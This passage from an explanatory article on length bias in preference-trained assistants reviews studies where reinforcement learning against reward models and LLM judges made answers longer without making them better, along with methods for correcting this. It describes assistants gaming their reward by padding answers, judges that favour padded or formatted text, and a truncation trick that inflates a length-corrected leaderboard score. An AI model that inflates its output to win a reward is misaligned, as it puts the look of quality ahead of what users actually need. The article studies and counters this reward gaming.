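| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in score came with longer answers. Few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so the researchers repeated the run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15 percent, but mainly because the total gain shrank from 0.82 points to 0.20. The gain at a fixed length was only 0.02 points in the first run and 0.03 in the second. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

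Length alone doesn't seem to explain the judges' preferences in the last two columns. The WebGPT assistant trained on the length-only reward averaged only 118 tokens, 18 more than the starting model and about half as many as the assistant trained on the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was just 48 percent. Training toward a length target must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the assistant reached its target by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 percent.

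The experiment shows that the learned reward, despite being trained on preference data, achieved little more than a crude length target. But this conclusion depends on OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which chose the winners in place of people. Singhal and colleagues caution that these models may themselves favor length, and we don't know which answers people would have preferred.

Some of the longer answers were better. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed the other options for another hundred words. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph concluding that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

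Always picking the longer answer would have matched only 55.7 percent of the labels in the original WebGPT data, yet length and reward had a correlation of 0.72, measured over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions on individual pairs during training. Predictions for most pairs remained uncertain, and the confident ones tended to favor the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Length seems to have been easy to learn from data in which the real reasons for a choice were hard to detect.

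When the same researchers trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, however, it scored longer answers slightly lower, and training on its scores did not make answers longer. A short refusal is often harmless, so raters had no reason to reward extra text. Answers also grew longer in Nvidia's experiment, which shows that the problem is not confined to small models.

### Where extra words raise the score most

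In the invented example, the bonus is 0.003 points per token at every length, but in real reward models it varies with length. To plot how the score changes with length, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to track the reward model's score as closely as possible from the answer's length alone. The score rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

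The bend at 100 tokens probably reflects the training data, a portion of HH-RLHF with mostly short answers, and other reward models' scores may level off at different lengths. The curve also shows only how scores vary with length across answers, not how padding a particular answer would change its score. Short answers may score badly because many are incomplete.

If the steep part of the curve does reflect a bonus for length, extra sentences would raise the score most for replies where brevity is most valuable, such as the 20-word instruction for restarting a laptop. A single correlation or average slope would understate the pressure to lengthen short answers and overstate it for long ones. A developer should therefore pad answers of several starting lengths, for example from 20 to 40 words and from 400 to 800, and report the results separately.

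### Language models as judges

LLM judges can have the same bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Saito and colleagues reported that LLM judges favored longer answers more than people did. The paper's definition of this bias includes choosing a longer answer over a shorter, more accurate one.

Recent tests give conflicting results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so scores range from −1 to +1.

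Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead used 2,391 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations with expert ratings. They correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. Their 21 judges included all five of Soumik's.

| Judge | Soumik: preference for the padded version | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
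| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The 21 judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the strongest models in early 2026, and none had a correlation above 0.011. Norman and colleagues concluded that the bias had become small, though only for the one set of judging instructions they used. But Llama 3.3 has one of the lowest correlations in the table and the strongest preference for padding. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also be the weaker one, which can hide such a preference. Correlations this close to zero are also odd because better answers are often longer, so even a fair judge should show some correlation.

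The padded pairs are better evidence on whether a judge rewards verbosity, but 50 pairs are too few to establish that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers brevity. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time, so the judges that did not favor padding were not just choosing the shorter answer. Without this control, a padding test could give a good score to a judge that prefers incomplete answers.

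Other studies suggest that the problem persists, at least for some judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their rewritten pairs and found that these judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that assess images as well as text have a stronger bias toward wordier versions of the same answer than they have from answer order.

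The judging task may matter as much as the model. The graders in Lin's exam study usually had a list of points to look for or an official answer, and they showed no sign of rewarding length. A judge told only to pick the better of two answers must use its own criteria. Most requests to an assistant have no official answer, but a developer could still list what a sufficient reply must contain, such as the ten-second instruction and a warning about unsaved work, and have the judge check for those points.

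Layout can distort a padding test, as it can an audit of raters. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly favored the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57 percent of the time.

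## Removing the length reward in training

A developer who finds that a reward model favors length can correct this in the preference data, the reward model, the scores it gives, or the training of the assistant. Longer answers are sometimes better, so any of these corrections can also remove the reward for useful content. Most published methods shorten answers, but it is harder to show that the shorter answers still contain what the user needs.

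### Changing the preference data

The simplest change to the data is to discard preference pairs until the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs in which the longer answer won until the numbers matched.

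On the WebGPT data, balancing moved the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. A fair reward model should lose a little accuracy, because raters lean slightly toward length, but not this much. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing doesn't guarantee a reward model that ignores length. Adding extra pairs to the WebGPT data worked better than discarding real ones. The correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 percent.

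Balancing cannot separate length from content within a pair, so Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used rewritten answers in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. Suppose a reward model prefers a 120-word reply about the frozen laptop to a 60-word one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compresses the long reply to about 60 words while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers the original short reply, the researchers conclude that length decided the first choice, and they add a training pair in which the short reply is preferred to the compressed one. They also use GPT-4o-mini to write versions of the answers with the same length but worse content, and add pairs in which the better content is preferred.

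Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was longer, diagnosed length bias in 47 percent of them, and produced about 412,000 new training pairs. They used these to retrain a reward model with 3 billion parameters. On pairs where people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, the retrained model made the same choice 49.3 percent of the time, up from 24.9 percent, so it no longer favored longer answers. But on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores 50 percent, it averaged only 50.6 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8 to 49.1 percent.

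The assistant trained on this reward model wrote answers 45 percent shorter than those of an assistant trained on the original reward model. It also won 32.6 percent of comparisons with Meta's Llama 2, while the other assistant won 28.5 percent. It is unclear how a reward model so close to chance produced this improvement. One possible explanation is that RewardBench's answers differ a great deal from the ones the assistant wrote during training.

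The new labels also depend on the reward model's reaction to the rewrites, not on a person's judgment. If GPT-4o-mini drops the warning about unsaved work while compressing a reply, the reward model may be right to change its preference, and training on the new pair then unfairly penalizes the longer answer. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the compressed and expanded versions kept the original meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1 percent of them. The longer answer had won in every original pair, so the corrections mainly favor shorter answers.

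Bharadwaj and colleagues took a simpler approach, adding training pairs in which the version with more of a surface feature, such as length or jargon, always loses. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the models kept their RewardBench accuracy. These figures cover all five features tested, so the improvement for length alone may be larger or smaller.

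People chose the longer version about a third of the time. If the longer version always loses in the training data, a reward model that learns this rule perfectly will score the shorter version higher in those cases too. A developer could avoid this by having people label a sample of the rewritten pairs and marking the longer version as the winner where they prefer it.

### Changing the reward model

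Another approach leaves the data alone and gives the reward model a separate place to store what it learns about length. ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two outputs on top of a shared network. Training ties one output to length and the other to quality, and the developer then uses only the quality score to train the assistant. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built on this design and added the following term to the training loss:

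|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with answer length and the length score closely follows answer length.

In later tests by other researchers, ODIN evidently corrected too little for length in one setting and too much in another. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter rose only from 56.9 to 59.5 percent. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their own 3-billion-parameter model, it halved the length of answers but cut the win rate from 28.5 to 11.3 percent.

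Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used a single score and a penalty for scoring long and short answers differently. They sorted answers into length bins and minimized

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_n)

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A larger λ pushes the bins' score distributions closer together.

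In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than subtracting a length penalty. But equal distributions are necessary, not sufficient, for ignoring length, as the researchers acknowledge. If the long answers in the data are worse on average, a reward model can reward padding and still produce the same scores in every bin. If the long answers are better on average, it can equalize the bins only by marking good content down.

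Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, makes use of the bent curve that they fitted between length and score. Every eight training steps, they switch between updating the curve and updating the reward model. The reward model's loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

where f(length) is the score that the curve predicts from length alone. Because the curve can bend, the method can remove a steep bonus below 100 tokens without imposing the same slope on long answers.

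| Reward model | Correct when the longer answer won | Correct when the shorter answer won | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Zhao and colleagues think the score in the first column dropped because the model lost a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100 percent there. But some of those longer answers were probably preferred because they were more informative, and the researchers concede that human preferences may depend on length.

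To test the effect on an assistant, the researchers had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and then trained assistants on the new labels with DPO. With the Qwen models, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. The length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the assistant would win if both models' answers were equally long, rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models they had already trained or downloaded. Their method, called nulling, removes the part of a reward model's internal representation that tracks length. They ran their mathematics test, which pairs a correct solution with a wrong one, before and after the correction.

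| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins, before and after | Wordy correct solution wins, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |

The four newer models had penalized wordy solutions too heavily. Nulling reduced this bias and barely lowered their accuracy on concise solutions, so a correction for length doesn't have to favor brevity. The method has limits, however. Without length as a cue, DeBERTa could not identify correct solutions, whether wordy or concise.

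### Correcting finished scores

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can still adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the typical score at each length and subtract it:

corrected gap = (r_A − r_B) − (f(length_A) − f(length_B))

Local regression estimates f at a given length by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. Suppose answers of 100 tokens typically score 1.0 and answers of 300 tokens 1.6. If one 300-token answer scores 0.5 points higher than a 100-token answer, the corrected gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

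A few hundred scored answers are enough to estimate the correction curve, and one processor can adjust 300,000 scores in 30 seconds. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 percentage points. Five models became slightly worse, none by much more than a point.

Correcting the reward scores for length also helped in training. Huang and colleagues had a reward model score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO. Before DPO, answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 1,967 characters. Training on the original scores raised the average to 2,404, and training on the corrected scores lowered it to 1,867. The length-controlled win rate was 51.4 percent with the correction and 41.8 percent without it.

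Subtracting a fixed 0.001 points per character did almost as well in that experiment, with a length-controlled win rate of 50.0 percent. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be too strong for one and negligible for another. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the fixed penalty changed almost nothing for Eurus-RM-7b, but it reduced the correlation between internlm2-7b-reward's ranking and an established one from 0.89 to 0.72. Local regression avoids this problem because it estimates the size of the correction from each reward model's scores.

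The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers are better, f includes some of that quality, and subtracting f removes it. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a constant that controls how much of f to subtract, but the developer still has to choose its value.

Using a single curve for many prompts creates a further problem. If recipes are both longer and higher-scoring than trivia answers, as in the earlier example, the curve will penalize long recipes relative to short ones. Lamparth and colleagues found a pattern like this when they tested the correction on five reward models. On a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three of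 these models the preference was stronger than the original bias. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate rose in two cases and fell in two.

Fitting a separate curve to each type of request might reduce the problem, but it would require more scored answers. A developer should at least check the correlation within prompts after applying the correction.

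### Penalizing length while training the assistant

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and charge the assistant for length. Singhal and colleagues used the adjusted reward

R′ = R + (1 − length / N) · σ

N is the length that the assistant should not exceed. Here σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the scores, not the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. It keeps the penalty in proportion to the scores. With N at 300 tokens and σ at 1, the penalty is 1/300, or about 0.0033 points, per token. That would slightly more than cancel the previous section's invented bonus of 0.003 points per token.

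On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise. Stricter versions generally made convergence harder. A likely reason on WebGPT is that only 2 percent of the original gain in reward had come from anything other than length, so there was little left to learn once length was no longer rewarded. Training did work on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94. However, LLM judges, which may favor length themselves, preferred the assistant trained with the penalty to the ordinary one only 44 percent of the time.

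The same researchers tried two other ways to limit length. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens instead of 230, and the resulting assistant won 45 percent of comparisons with the ordinary one. Leaving overly long answers out of training produced 127-token answers and a 48 percent win rate on WebGPT, but training failed on the other two datasets.

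#### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A subtracted penalty has a basic weakness: the assistant can earn reward by being brief even when its answer is useless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that training with such penalties quickly shortened answers and severely reduced their quality at every penalty weight they tried. They proposed multiplying the reward instead:

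R′ = R · 1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

The reward R lies between 0 and 1, and the average length is taken over several of the assistant's answers to the same prompt. With α at 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. A good answer with a reward of 0.8 earns 0.60 at average length and 0.48 at double that length. A useless answer with a reward of 0.05 cannot earn more than 0.05, however short it is.

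Li and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, using a set of difficult chat prompts.

| Training | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,171 | 77.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,343 | 90.6 |
| With the multiplied penalty | 1,178 | 92.8 |

With the penalty, the assistant improved just as much and its answers stayed the same length. The reward model that doubled answer length in the second row was Skywork-Llama-8B, which scored wordy solutions too low in the table above. A developer who had tested it only on mathematics would have expected shorter answers.

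Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt also allows for differences between tasks, so instructions for reinstalling an operating system aren't penalized for being longer than a one-line tip. But if every answer in the group is verbose, the least verbose one still counts as short, because the formula doesn't estimate how long an answer needs to be. When α, the strength of the penalty, was set to 1, answers became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's. Li and colleagues therefore ran a short trial and chose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always earned at least the group's average reward.

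#### Length in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate score to penalize, but it can still favor length because it measures each answer's gain in probability by adding up a contribution from every token. If every token contributes the same 0.01, a 300-token answer gets a total of 3 and a 20-token answer gets only 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues' survey describes several remedies. Ryan Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO objective. SimPO normalizes for length and drops the starting model as a reference, and SamPO corrects the part of the calculation that accumulates with length. Normalizing removes the automatic advantage of more tokens, but it doesn't create a preference for brevity. An assistant can also raise a per-token average by adding filler, because filler is often easy to predict.

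#### Side effects of a penalty

A length penalty can change more than length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary requests with penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 points per token, running each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
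| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the length penalty, answers became 17 percent shorter, but the assistant also got more facts wrong and stated its answers with more confidence. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed both problems. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because expressions of doubt add words, and that reward models already tend to favor confident answers.

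Removing the length reward could also make an assistant more likely to flatter users. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreement requires more explanation. In the penalty experiment, however, the assistant did not become measurably more likely to give in to users.

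These results come from one small model, and a gentler penalty, or one applied by multiplication, might do less harm. They are still a reason to measure factual accuracy and confidence whenever a correction shortens answers, because someone with little attention to spare is less likely to check a short, confident reply that is wrong.

### How much of the length reward to remove

Most of these methods aim to remove any relation between length and score, which is right only if extra length has no value. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.003 points per token put a 300-token answer 0.6 points ahead of a 100-token one. Suppose 0.001 of that bonus reflects information that readers value, so that 0.2 points of the lead are justified. Subtracting the whole bonus produces a tie, although readers would choose the longer answer about 55 percent of the time, or σ(0.2). Subtracting only 0.002 points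 per token would preserve the justified lead.

No single slope suits every question, however. Bu and colleagues therefore let the value of length vary with the prompt, in a method called adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM):

score = quality score + w(prompt) · length score

The quality and length scores come from separate outputs, as in ODIN. A third output computes the weight w from the prompt, and the reward model learns all three from the raters' choices. Ideally, w would be close to zero for a question about restarting a laptop and larger for one about reinstalling its operating system.

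Bu and colleagues compared ALBM against balancing and ODIN on WebGPT, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" ones, where length should count, and "length-neutral" ones, where it should not. The assistant's answers averaged 198 tokens before training.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Assistant's average tokens |
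|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, as would be expected from overcorrection. ALBM made fewer errors there and had the highest overall accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the trained assistants with the uncorrected one, the ALBM assistant won 37 percent of comparisons and lost 28 percent. The balanced assistant won 25 percent and lost 45 percent, and the ODIN assistant won 28 percent and lost 31 percent.

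The two groups of pairs are less informative than their names suggest. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by whether the question needed detail. If a hurried rater preferred a padded answer, that could therefore count as evidence that length mattered. Their examples are also debatable. For instance, they say a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a longer answer, although many people who ask for this want a simple one.

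In a separate test on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, ALBM relied on length more on topics where people's ratings were more closely tied to it, which is better evidence that the weight adapts to the topic. But if raters overvalue length more on legal questions than on baking questions, ALBM will learn that bias too. Separating useful length from padding would require judgments on answers with controlled content, such as the rewritten pairs that Kim and colleagues used. The weight w still depends only on the prompt, not on the user's state.

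### Checking a correction before using it

No test on a fixed set of answers can show that a correction will work in training. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting assistants. The correction succeeded in one case. In the others, it shifted the assistant toward another bias, with or without an overall improvement, or made its answers worse. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting, but it explains why a reward model can pass an audit and still produce a bad assistant.

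Researchers who surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction found that none reported enough to show that a method had removed one bias without creating or worsening another. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two starting assistants and measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.

The assistants trained in the experiments above had at most 9 billion parameters. Employees of Meta, Alibaba and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, co-wrote some of the studies, but results on small open models do not show how well these methods work on the companies' largest assistants. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model is closer in size, and its answers stayed the same length when it was trained with the multilingual reward model, without any of these corrections. Using better judgments may therefore sometimes be an alternative to correcting biased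 ones.

The table lists what each method requires and a result that should make a developer suspect overcorrection.

| Method | What it needs | Sign of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing pairs by length | Enough data to discard many pairs | Accuracy falls toward chance, or answers become shorter than before training |
| Rewritten pairs | A language model to write them and people to check a sample | The reward model picks the shorter version more often than people do |
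| Separate length and quality scores (ODIN) | A new reward model with two outputs | Errors rise sharply where extra text was useful |
| Equal scores across length bins | A new reward model and many answers of each length | Detailed, correct answers lose their lead over thin ones |
| Fitted length curve (FiMi-RM) | A second small network during training | Accuracy falls where people had good reason to choose the longer answer |
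| Nulling | Access to the reward model's internal representation | Wordy correct answers start losing to wrong ones |
| Post-hoc calibration | A few hundred scored answers | Scores fall with length among answers to the same prompt |
| Subtracted penalty | A weight suited to the reward model's scale | Training stalls, or factual accuracy falls |
| Multiplied penalty | Several answers per prompt and rewards that are never negative | Answers shrink but barely improve on the starting model |
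| Length-adjusted DPO | A changed training objective | Long procedures lose necessary steps |
| Weight that varies with the prompt (ALBM) | Reliable judgments on many kinds of question | Answers to questions that need detail start losing |

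## Comparing models without rewarding length

To find out whether shortening an assistant's answers made it better, a developer can have people or an LLM judge compare the new answers with the old ones. But if the judges favor length, the shorter answers can lose even when they leave out nothing useful. One solution is to estimate how the comparison would go if the old and new versions wrote equally long answers. Another is to measure how much longer each answer is than the question required.

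### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well assistants follow instructions. An assistant answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge and the baseline are both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the assistant's answer is better, and the assistant's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The test's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data they examined. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that longer answers could raise a model's score considerably.

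Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the assistant's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(assistant's answer preferred) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ · tanh((length_m − length_b) / s)

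instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The subscripts m and b stand for the assistant and the baseline, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term is the assistant's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to them. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. In the instruction term, γ_x describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how strongly that difficulty affects each model.

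The researchers first estimate γ_x for every instruction from all the models' results. They then fit the remaining values for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

A hypothetical assistant has a model term of 0.4 and a length term of 0.5 on an instruction of average difficulty, where the third term is zero. Its predicted chance of winning is σ(0.9), or 71 percent. Removing the length term gives the length-controlled figure, σ(0.4), or 60 percent. A second assistant with the same model term but shorter answers might have a length term of −0.5. Its predicted chance of winning would be σ(−0.1), or 48 percent, but its length-controlled figure would also be 60 percent.

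Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling several models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Ordinary: detailed | Ordinary: standard | Ordinary: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
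| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate by 41 points. With length control, the range shrank to about 10 points, and Mixtral's score hardly moved. The correction worked less well for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a model prompted to be concise can leave out something useful. The regression also estimates φ from differences among one model's answers, so if nearly all of them are shorter than the baseline's by the same amount, it can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

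Length control also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the increase is 0.07, so chance could account for it. Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its voters may respond to surface features. The closer agreement therefore suggests that length influenced the LLM judge more than it influenced the voters, but it doesn't show that the correction removed exactly the right amount.

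The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, moved up 20 places. A model that the company Snorkel trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, moved down eight. The largest losses were among open models with preference training. Dubois and colleagues think such models exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

A dishonest developer could exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate of the resulting set was 3.7 percent. But short answers always lost and answers of equal length won, so the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9 percent at equal length. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small, which reduced the figure to 12.2 percent and had almost no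 effect on ordinary models.

They also tried two simpler corrections. The first averages two win rates, one for the assistant's answers that are longer than the baseline's and one for those that are shorter. This method was far easier to cheat than the regression, and the same truncation trick raised the score by 40.8 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was harder to cheat than the regression, but it agreed slightly less well with the Arena ranking, and its results are harder to interpret as win rates.

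### Style control on the public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows a correction for length much like AlpacaEval's. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced this correction as "style control".

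Style control adds four features to the regression that produces the scores: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature compares the two answers relative to their combined total:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

A 20-token difference gives a value of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Once the features are rescaled to be comparable, the regression estimates a coefficient for each feature and a score for each model. The scores describe how well each model does when the two answers have the same style.

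*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis. The table gives the coefficients for length and formatting from both analyses. A larger number means voters' choices depended more on that feature.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
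| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient both times. Lists seem to matter a lot when the regression omits length, but most of their effect disappears when length is included, presumably because answers with lists are also longer. If one unit of the rescaled feature is a standard deviation, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.249 means the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 56 percent of the time.

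When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had a large coefficient but didn't explain every change in rank. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when they controlled for formatting alone, so its plain layout seems to have lost it more votes than its brevity did. In the 2025 analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick moved down and Claude 3.7 moved up. Friendly answers had an advantage over neutral ones, but it was much smaller than the advantage longer answers had over shorter ones.

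Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from votes in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it extended the style-control regression to two other biases it had found in a new type of vote, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

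Anyone who quotes an Arena rank should therefore say whether it comes from the ranking with or without length control. Neither version is definitive. LMSYS warn that because the votes are observational, the length coefficient may partly reflect real quality. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond mainly to information and only indirectly to length. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and "information mass", which is the amount of content. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds to what is in the request.

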